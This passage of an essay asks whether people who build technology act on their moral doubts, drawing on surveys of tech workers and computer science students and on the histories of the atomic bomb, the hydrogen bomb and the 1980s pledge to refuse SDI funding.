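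Among senior managers who had seen a harmful decision, 26% left as a result, a rate similar to that of the AI workers. They may have been better able to afford to leave, or may have felt more responsible for what the company did.

### What students did when they looked for work

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. This is an earlier point, when declining the work means not applying for the job. The respondents had built little to feel remorse about, so the study concerns the wider category of moral unease. Its advantage over the other surveys is that it compares what people say about their principles with something they have done.

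The students first ranked what mattered to them in a job, from 1 (most important) to 7 (least). Pay came first with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01, ahead of only the write-in option, "other". The students then listed the large technology companies they had applied to, and 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

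Respondents then gave their views on five uses of their labour: military work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy and harm to people's mental health. A "slight concern" meant avoiding teams known to take part directly, a "concern" meant avoiding any team that might take part, and a "strong concern" meant not applying to any company known to be involved. Among final-year students and recent graduates, the share with a strong concern ranged from 9% for environmental damage to 23% for harm to mental health.

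Students whose answers conflicted with their applications were shown examples of the company's conduct and reported whether they had known about it. Final-year students and graduates answered in 72 cases, 12 to 17 per issue. In 45 of the 72, they had already known at least part of what they were shown, so ignorance explains only some of the conflicts. Some conflicts were also only apparent, since a student with a slight concern about military work could consistently apply to a company with military contracts, as long as the job was in another department.

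Of the concerned students who had applied to such a company, 55% said they were now less likely to apply there. That is probably a few dozen people at most. They had also just read about the company's misconduct in a survey that had asked for their moral views, which invites respectable answers. Being "less likely" to apply is also less than withdrawing an application.

The students were often blunt, and one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Canadians tended to write about needing any job at all, while Americans more often mentioned the rewards. About a fifth of those who would not change their minds said salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, and about as many said all large companies end up doing such things. Students also commonly argued that someone else would do the work if they refused. Abdalla and colleagues classed 18% of respondents' explanations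 of their views as moral disengagement, including one from a student who thought surveillance was harmless because he had nothing to hide.

### Do people know that others share their doubts?

Abdalla and colleagues also asked each student which level of concern best described *most* graduates looking for work in the field. On mental health, 26% of students had no concern themselves, but 43% thought that most graduates had none. On the environment, the figures were 21% and 37%. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care.

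Their most striking gaps are weaker evidence than they look. On privacy, 22% of students felt strong concern and only 1% attributed strong concern to the field. But the question was about most graduates, who do not feel strong concern, so a perfectly informed student would also have avoided that answer. The "no concern" answers are better evidence. Roughly three-quarters of the students had at least some concern about mental health and the environment, so the many who described the typical graduate as indifferent were mistaken. The error did not extend to military work, where nearly half of the students had no concern and a similar share thought the field had none. The gap on exploitative working conditions could have been due to chance.

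This kind of mistake can keep itself going. When a student talks herself out of her doubts and applies anyway, her classmates see someone without doubts and conclude that objecting would make them conspicuous. One student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with the research asked not to be named in the paper, for fear that the association would damage their career. In *IT Brew*, Duca advised working developers to find colleagues with the same hesitation before objecting, so as not to seem like a "complainer", but someone who assumes that nobody else is troubled will not look for such colleagues.

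### Why the rates differ

| Survey | People counted | What they reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miklian and Hoelscher | Bay Area developers | Would refuse or escalate an imagined request | 26% |
| Miller and Coldicutt | UK workers who had seen a potentially harmful decision | Had left a company over it | 18% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Students who had applied to a company whose conduct concerned them | Were less likely to apply there | 55% |

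Much of the spread comes from how much each answer would require people to give up. Someone can tell a researcher that they are now less likely to apply without losing anything, whereas resigning means giving up a salary. Since people generally do less than they intend, the 26% and the 55% are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

Forty-seven per cent of the British workers remembered going to a manager or human resources, but only 26% of the Californians imagined refusing or escalating. This is puzzling if people exaggerate their future courage, because the imagined figure should then be higher. Part of the reason may be that the British workers chose their own examples. Someone who noticed a questionable decision and did nothing may have forgotten it, or never thought of it as harmful, and so would not be among the 287. All the Californians responded to the same request, including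 those who saw nothing wrong with it.

The job market may also have mattered. In Britain in 2019, 93% of employers had struggled in the previous year to fill technology roles, so a worker who complained or resigned could expect to find another job. The North American students were looking for work when unemployment among young Canadians was 14.5%. These surveys cannot isolate the effect of the job market, because they also differ in country, question and type of respondent. Willingness is also not the only limit. Research by David Widder and colleagues found that engineers often lack the power to fix a problem they have noticed.

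These surveys may also overrepresent people who care about ethics. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, acknowledges that people with strong opinions about ethics may be more willing to take part, and that respondents may give socially acceptable answers. Its researchers paid participants, which can attract people with less commitment to the subject but also some who answer carelessly. They excluded 38 respondents for failing attention checks, including one who finished the survey in 19 seconds. Abdalla and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by describing their study as one about job preferences, and they raised no moral questions until students had said which companies they had applied to. Even so, they think their volunteers were probably more socially engaged than the average student. If so, ethics may matter even less in the typical job search than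 the study's ranking suggests.

### Asking AI workers about action

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about their beliefs more often than their actions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for instance, surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research, their beliefs about the dangers and the arguments that changed their minds. Its stated aims do not include finding out whether the worried experts had turned down work.

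In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) asked about action, but at the level of projects instead of people. They asked AI practitioners to describe systems that their organizations had abandoned or decided not to build, and systems that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The second question captures cases that normally go unrecorded, in which someone had doubts and the work continued. Because the researchers recruited through professional networks and collected examples, the survey cannot show how often either outcome occurs across the profession.

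Chappidi and Singh also searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organization had abandoned a system, 77 of them after its release. Such public records include few projects that ended early. Across their two sources, Chappidi and Singh found that organizations often stop for reasons unrelated to ethics, and they list cost, poor performance, missing data and a change of priorities among the possible reasons. A cancelled project is therefore weak evidence that anyone working on it had moral doubts.

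The most directly relevant survey is by AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its questions cover what concerns they are aware of, how they evaluate them, which channels they could use and what stops them from speaking up. To protect respondents, AIWI collects no internet addresses and makes every question optional, including the name of the employer. It therefore verifies that respondents work at these companies in other ways, such as asking about trivial details that only an insider would know. Employees who already have something to report are the most likely to respond to such an organization, so the survey will probably overestimate the share with concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

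## What did the builders of the atomic and hydrogen bombs do with their doubts?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 that fear had largely gone, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project carried on, with Japan as the target. These scientists therefore lost their original reason for the work at about the same time, before it was finished.

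The atomic bomb's builders worked at several sites under General Leslie Groves of the US Army. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, directed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had done much of the early research on reactors and plutonium, and Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran a pilot plant for producing plutonium.

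### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat had scruples about the atomic bomb before he began working on it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he realized in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible and agonized over whether to pursue the idea. He consulted his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said he would not do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided to go ahead. He reasoned that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one, and he proposed the research to James Chadwick, his head of department at Liverpool. Early in 1944 he followed Chadwick to Los Alamos as part of the British team.

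Rotblat gradually lost his justification there. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat saw the remark as a betrayal of an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat decided to leave when Chadwick told him in October 1944 that, according to Allied intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked him but was not what finally made him leave.

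Chadwick disliked Rotblat's decision to leave and warned that it would cause trouble with the Americans. He later told Rotblat that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had shown him a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. Rotblat had supposedly arranged to fly from England to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the dates and places the agents had recorded, but the file contained what he called "a grain of truth". He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

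Rotblat's resignation, the best known in the history of nuclear weapons, appeared at the time to be for family reasons. If he had never published his account, most historians would probably not have counted him among the people who acted on their doubts. He told his interviewer that for a long time he had not wanted to discuss it, and that he wrote the essay only after an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him.

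*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some aspects of the account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), his biographer Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". Brown also shows that Rotblat kept working in nuclear physics after he left the bomb project. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool to revive the department and organize the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. The two then planned a large particle accelerator.

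By Brown's account, Rotblat decided after Hiroshima to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics. He started with part-time work on thyroid imaging and blood disorders, and became a full-time medical physicist only in 1950, at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick had warned him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and that he would never be elected if he took the hospital job. The Society did not elect him until he was 86.

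Rotblat belongs first under refusal or resignation, and later under changed research direction. He was also a policy advocate who helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Remorse in the strict sense had little to do with his resignation in December 1944, since nobody had yet used the bomb. He left because the work no longer served the purpose that had overcome his scruples.

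### Why the others stayed

Rotblat could not discuss his decision with colleagues at the time, but from earlier and later conversations he gathered three explanations of why troubled scientists stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peacetime. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat had gone, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

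Rotblat thought all three groups were a minority. Most of the scientists, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. This was his impression, partly formed years later, and he had an obvious interest in the contrast. Others remembered something closer to absent-mindedness. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman, one of the younger physicists at Los Alamos, told the BBC that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany surrendered.

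Few people left the atomic bomb project for any reason. The speaker in one oral history at the Nuclear Museum said that the Swiss physicist Felix Bloch left very early, but knew of no other departures until it was clear in 1945 that the bomb would work. Some people had refused to join. Lise Meitner, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, answered an invitation with "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* Refusals like hers are easy to miss because staff lists don't include people who never joined.

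When asked why he had acted differently, Rotblat said that somebody in any large group has to be at the end of the spectrum. He also felt unusually responsible because he had proposed the work in Liverpool, whereas most of his colleagues had been recruited. Leaving was also easier for him because he answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and a laboratory in Liverpool was glad to have him. Some of the young men at Los Alamos were soldiers and could not resign.

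### Objections from Chicago

The scientists in Chicago had solved their main problems by 1944, so they had more time than their colleagues at Los Alamos to think about what would follow. Byers describes younger scientists organizing seminars on the subject even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck put its objections in writing.

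In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued more from strategy than from guilt. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and that the country could not monopolize the world's uranium. Its superior industry would give it more bombs than its rivals, but a larger stockpile could not stop a surprise attack on its crowded cities. They believed that only an international agreement could prevent such an attack, and that suddenly bombing Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

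They also thought that if no agreement was likely, even a demonstration might be unwise, since it would start the arms race sooner, when the American lead was still small.

The committee thought the bomb could be used against Japan if Japan refused to surrender after a demonstration, and if the United Nations and the American public approved. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) emphasizes this, and blames Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, for the myth that the committee unconditionally opposed an atomic attack.

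Compton sent the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering memo that Byers thinks was meant to weaken its effect. In the memo, Compton complained that the committee had left out considerations that, as Byers points out, it had discussed. The report was also late, because a government committee that included Stimson had already agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb as soon as possible. Four scientists who advised that government committee, including Oppenheimer and Compton, then considered the question again. According to Atomic Archive's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political, social and military problems.

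When the scientists asked to publish the Franck Report in 1946, Army censors removed several political passages, at least one of which had nothing to do with military secrets. Wellerstein later found the original and deciphered a sentence that someone had typed over and inked out (*The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, 2012). The sentence expressed the fear that an unannounced attack might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite certain of the word "nascent".

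### The poll of July 1945

Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. It is a rare thing in this history, because it includes people who had no objection. Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory's day-to-day work, had section chiefs show the questions to members of their groups, who each put the number of one option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

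| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in making Japan surrender promptly, at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Stage a military demonstration in Japan, then give Japan another opportunity to surrender before making full use of the bomb | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Stage an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then give Japan a new opportunity to surrender before making full use of the bomb | 39 | 26% |
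| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but show its effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all developments as secret as possible, and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The transcribed memo dates the poll to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first test explosion on 16 July. Thursday 12 July would fit both the weekday and that sequence, so the error is probably in the day of the month.

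The result depends heavily on how one groups the answers. Options 2 and 3, which called for a demonstration followed by another chance for Japan to surrender, together received 108 votes (72%). Adding option 1 gives 131 people (87%) who would accept full military use in the end. Only 19 would have withheld the bomb from the war altogether. Option 2 is ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base.

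Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, took advantage of this by combining options 1 and 2 and writing that 61% of the scientists favoured using the bomb in a military setting. More than two-thirds of that 61% had asked for a demonstration and a pause.

The 127 voters who wanted something more cautious than option 1 matter most for the link between unease and restraint. The Nuclear Museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. If that is right, none of the 127 resigned over the matter. This is less damning than it sounds, because Chicago's part of the job was mostly done and a resignation in July would not have delayed the bomb. The scientists were also voting on government policy, not on whether they would keep working, and many may never have connected the two.

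### The petition that Truman never saw

Leo Szilard wanted more than a secret ballot, and in July 1945 he drafted a petition to President Harry Truman. He had helped start the project in 1939 by persuading Albert Einstein to write to Truman's predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt. Szilard softened the petition's wording after colleagues objected to the first draft. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had first published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the "moral responsibilities" involved before deciding.

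Seventy people in Chicago signed Szilard's petition, including Szilard himself, the laboratory's assistant director, junior chemists, a technician and two soldiers. The microbiologist Howard Gest had signed a similar petition as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, and decades later he went to the National Archives to find out what had happened to it. His paper *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, where an earlier writer had reported 88. Unlike Szilard's petition, the Oak Ridge text recommended that the United States describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Including an earlier petition of 13 July, which had 18 signatures, Gest counted about 152 signers in all. He used 67 for Chicago, so the published list of 70 would raise the total slightly.

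The petition hardly circulated at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller, later the chief promoter of the hydrogen bomb, out of passing it round. Teller said afterwards he regretted taking this advice, but Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the president, but his colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Groves had Compton send it to him through Nichols, then held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put the petition in the secret file. An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

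The officials justified this in a memo of May 1946. They wrote that the "proper authorities" had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to give their views through the scientific panel, on which Oppenheimer and Compton had recommended military use. One dissenter, Ralph Bard, did get an interview with Truman at the White House. Bard, an under-secretary of the Navy, disagreed with using the bomb without warning. As a senior official, he did not need to send his opinion through Groves.

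The petition probably would not have changed anything even if Truman had read it. Szilard did not expect it to. He wanted scientists to go on record against bombing cities, and the Army prevented even that by keeping the petition secret until 1958. The signers may have run some risk. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later lists in the same file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though he does not name anyone who lost a job because of them. The dates might show how quickly the signers left, but a historian would need the same dates for colleagues who did not sign to tell whether the signers left any faster.

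The committee, the voters and the signers all count as objecting inside the organization. Only Szilard went further, leaving physics after the war for biology, where he studied how bacteria grow and mutate. This counts as a changed research direction, although Gest does not say how much the bomb influenced his decision.

### Oppenheimer's guilt

Oppenheimer's exact words in his most famous expression of remorse are uncertain. He met Truman on 25 October 1945 to argue for international control of atomic energy, and said something about blood on hands. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the story through its many versions. The earliest is a 1946 memo in which Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent the meeting wringing his hands and saying that they had blood on them. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded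 Truman telling much the same story later that year. Dean Acheson, Truman's former Secretary of State, made it famous in a 1969 interview in which he claimed to have been in the room, though Truman's appointment calendar shows that he was not.

In some versions of the remark, Oppenheimer spoke for others. A biographer who had interviewed him quotes him as saying "we have blood on our hands", and in another version he says that some atomic scientists felt this way. The wording matters because he was confessing if he said "I", but reporting the mood of his profession if he said "some scientists". The two best sources go back to Truman, who found the remark irritating and enjoyed retelling it.

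Two years later, in the public lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer again used the plural, saying that "the physicists have known sin" and that this was a knowledge they could not lose. Time's *Science Expiation* reported the lecture in 1948 and noted that he did not want scientists to stop their research, even if they could. In a December 1966 letter to the physicist David Bohm, near the end of his life, he denied ever having expressed regret for what he did at Los Alamos. He seems to have felt guilty about an outcome without wishing that he had refused the work, a common state of mind that is hard to classify.

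Oppenheimer had resigned as director of Los Alamos nine days before he met Truman, so nothing he said at the meeting could have caused his departure. He stayed involved in weapons policy. He advised the State Department on international control, and in May 1946 he wrote to Truman opposing a plan to test atomic bombs on warships. He argued that the test was pointless because everyone already knew that a ship would sink if an atomic bomb hit it. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the group of scientists who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. In that role he supported building more and better fission bombs, including small ones for battlefield use.

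Up to 1949, Oppenheimer therefore combined policy advocacy with objection inside the organization. He had strong reasons to stay, since few scientists had as much influence and he would have lost it by leaving. But he advised on the production of atomic bombs, so he did not hold back from the work, whatever he felt about it.

### A lobby in an attic

Other scientists took their case to Congress and the public. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes this to Oppenheimer's failure with Truman. That can be only part of the reason, because by Gest's account the Oak Ridge scientists had formed an association to discuss such questions in 1944 or early 1945. In November 1945, groups from several sites joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists.

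Time visited its headquarters in early 1946 and found a fifth-floor attic in Washington, occupied by young scientists who were nearly broke. Nine out of ten had never voted. Their chairman, Willie Higinbotham, was working 70 hours a week. They wanted to defeat the May-Johnson bill, which they thought would leave atomic energy under military influence, and pass Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Oppenheimer had at first supported the May-Johnson bill, to the dismay of many younger colleagues.

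The Franck Report, which had failed as a warning within the project, now helped to give its writers credibility outside it. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the report, asked the Army to declassify it as part of the campaign for the McMahon bill. The officer who passed on the request guessed the motive, which was to show that scientists had seen the political problems before the bombs fell.

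McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. According to FAS's *Our History*, the Federation was "instrumental" in passing it and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. The Federation may overstate its own influence, and the scientists had powerful allies in the Senate. Still, they organized quickly and obtained the civilian control they asked for.

The Act was a success for policy advocacy, but it changed who managed the weapons without limiting their number. By the US government's count, the country had nine nuclear weapons in 1946, before the new civilian commission took over from the Army, and 299 in 1950. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan at the United Nations.

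### Why did so many leave in 1946?

Time also reported that scientists had walked out on the Manhattan Project "almost to a man". Most of them probably left for reasons other than restraint. The war had ended, and many were only on leave from a university. Their complaints to the magazine were mostly about working conditions. The chemist Harold Urey said that men were going where they could work with "less heckling" and without armed guards. Sam Allison, who directed a new research institute in Chicago, wanted to publish his results, while the Army wanted to pay scientists to produce things and keep quiet. Oppenheimer came closer to a moral reason when he said that they would all still be at Los Alamos if it could become a laboratory for peace.

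Leaving Los Alamos proved little about a scientist's view of weapons. Teller had just left as well, and called the situation there "catastrophic", but he had no objection to weapons and later became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

These departures resemble those at the invented firm that closed its weapons division, where remorseful and untroubled engineers left at the same rate and the lift was 1. Time gave no figures, so we can't calculate the lift, but if nearly everyone left, the remorseful scientists cannot have been much more likely to leave than the rest. The scientists' later choices are a better test, because from 1949 the government wanted many of them back.

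### The hydrogen bomb

The first atomic bombs released energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, would also fuse light atoms, and could be made hundreds of times more powerful. Research on it had gone slowly since the war. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, and Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build the Super.

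The General Advisory Committee met at the end of October to consider whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present, with Oppenheimer in the chair, advised against it, although they put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even. Six of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil "in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

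This was an unusually direct moral objection from people at the centre of a weapons programme, but it concerned one particular weapon. The same committee recommended producing more fission bombs. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and sent a letter. He deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should hold back. Four years earlier he had served on the seven-member Franck committee.

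On 31 January 1950 Truman overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb. Four days later twelve physicists, meeting in New York, issued a statement. They said that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however righteous its cause, and asked the United States to declare that it would never use one first. They neither asked it to stop the research nor promised to stay out of the work themselves. They allowed one justification for developing the bomb, which was to prevent its use. A signer could therefore work on it without breaking his word, and at least one did.

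Hans Bethe, one of the twelve, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. When Teller tried to recruit him in the autumn of 1949 to work on the hydrogen bomb, Bethe was tempted, but he refused after long conversations with his friend Victor Weisskopf, another of the twelve. He then signed the statement and wrote a magazine article against the weapon. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, he changed his mind and resumed work at Los Alamos, at first hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. After a workable design appeared in 1951, he helped to develop it and spent several months of 1952 at the laboratory. In November of that year, the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device.

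In 1968 Bethe told the *New York Times Magazine* why he had worked on the bomb. The Cold War had seemed about to become a real war, somebody else would work on the bomb if he did not, and at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. The last two reasons are the replacement argument and the argument that an insider can do more good than an outsider. He said that his reasoning had seemed quite logical, but that he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist". He had been harder on himself under oath in 1954, when he said that his inner troubles were still with him and that "maybe I have done the wrong thing".

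Fermi took a similar path but said less about it. He called the weapon evil in 1949, then spent part of the next summer at Los Alamos working on calculations for it. His results, like those of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, suggested that the existing design would fail. Oppenheimer neither joined the technical work nor resigned from the committee. The government still punished him for his opposition. As Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* recounts, the government held a humiliating security hearing at which a colleague testified against him, and then revoked his clearance.

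### "Technically sweet"

At that hearing, in 1954, Oppenheimer explained why the resistance of 1949 had collapsed. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

A problem is technically sweet when its solution is so elegant and clearly workable that a scientist finds it hard to leave alone. The 1949 design for the Super was neither elegant nor clearly workable. It relied on the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a mass of fusion fuel, and calculations kept showing that the fuel would stop burning. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a design in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fuel before it ignites, so that it burns far more readily. Oppenheimer called the old programme "a tortured thing" and the new one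 "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

People usually quote Oppenheimer's remark as a confession that scientists put curiosity before conscience. It does match the explanation Rotblat heard most often from the colleagues who stayed, who wanted to see the test before discussing the bomb's use. But Oppenheimer's testimony also supports a less damning reading, because he went on to say that once the design was plainly sound, the remaining issues were military, political and humane. In 1949 an objector could say that the Super was immoral and also that it was a poor use of scarce material. After 1951 only the moral argument was left, and Truman had already rejected it. The Russians might also be able to build such a design, so the case for the United States holding back alone had become weaker.

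Either way, the episode is evidence against treating the 1949 objections as a prediction of what the objectors would do. They already believed the weapon would probably work, so their moral case did not depend on its being impossible. Yet within two years, the Korean War and a better bomb design were enough to change the minds of several of them.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Outcome category | Restraint? |
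|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Refusal or resignation | Yes |
| Rotblat, 1945–50 | Changed research direction, with policy advocacy | Yes |
| Franck committee and petition signers, 1945 | Objection inside the organization | No |
| Szilard after the war | Changed research direction, with policy advocacy | Yes, though perhaps not from remorse |
| Oppenheimer, 1945–49 | Policy advocacy and objection inside the organization | No |
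| Federation of American Scientists, 1945–46 | Policy advocacy | No |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Objection inside the organization | No |
| The twelve physicists, 1950 | Policy advocacy | No |
| Bethe, 1949 to mid-1950 | Refusal or resignation | Yes, for less than a year |
| Bethe, mid-1950 to 1952 | Nothing, in that he resumed the work | No |

No case belongs under "project halted or limited". The labels describe what each group did together, so they can leave out individual members who later quietly turned down weapons work.

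In the spring of 1950 Bethe would have counted as a case of remorse leading to restraint, but by 1952 he would have counted as a case of it failing to. He then campaigned for decades to limit nuclear testing, and in 1995, aged 89, he called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons, work he had long since given up himself. By contrast, physicists who objected to missile defence in the 1980s promised to refuse funding for it before they had taken any.

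## Did physicists who vowed to refuse missile-defence money keep their word?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by inventing a shield that would destroy missiles in flight. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It included work on lasers, interceptors and the software needed to control them.

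In 1984, SDI's managers set up an office to fund research at universities and small businesses. Its recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 quickly brought in about 3,000 inquiries from scientists. That summer, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to promise to refuse the money.

Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and David Wright, a young researcher, started the Cornell campaign. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999), Wright had begun reading about nuclear weapons after seeing *The Day After Trinity*, the documentary in which Robert Wilson looked back on Los Alamos. Wilson and Hans Bethe had both become Cornell professors, and their outspokenness on military policy made the physics department more receptive to the protest.

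Thomsen (2018) reprints the pledge in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signers argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population, and that a more limited defence would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI money to bring secrecy into university research. They also thought scientists who accepted it would lend their institutions' prestige to the programme and help it win support in Congress. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

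Most of the signers had never worked on missile defence, so few can have been expressing remorse. They were uneasy about work they might do in future. But unlike the petitioners of 1945, who had asked the president to hold back, these physicists pledged to refuse missile-defence money themselves, and others could check whether they did.

### Who signed and who asked for money

Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by May 1986. Later that year the signers numbered 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a special issue of a magazine opposed to military research, put the American total at over 7,000 by early 1988. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated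 physics departments.

Support for the pledge varied between universities. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* gave a figure of 75% for Princeton's physicists, while The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that a third of Harvard's had signed. Unlike a list of famous dissenters, these figures also account for physicists who did not sign, such as the other 20 at Illinois.

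The 3,000 inquiries are harder to interpret, because people who asked about a grant did not have to take one, and some may later have signed the pledge. Still, many researchers were clearly interested in SDI. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had expressed interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, all fields of obvious use to missile defence.

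### How many had anything to refuse?

The pledge to refuse missile-defence money was easy to keep for any physicist who was never offered it. The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, later used the pledge as a case study in ethics. In APS's *Interface with the Public*, students consider a beginner whose adviser already pays for her research from another grant and who has no plans to apply for any funding. They discuss whether it is misleading for her to promise not to apply for money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

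Suppose, for illustration, that SDI would have funded one in twenty of the 3,850 senior signers. About 190 people would then have had money to refuse. Even if all of them had broken their word, 95% of the senior signers would have kept it. A historian would need to know how many of those 190 kept their word to judge how well the pledge predicted restraint.

Nobody seems to have published an answer or compared the signatures with a list of grants, though there is no well-known case of a signer taking SDI money. Most signers who were offered money probably refused it, because the pledge was recent and specific, and their colleagues knew about it. In a department where 53 of 73 people had signed, a signer who then accepted a grant would have had to justify it to the others.

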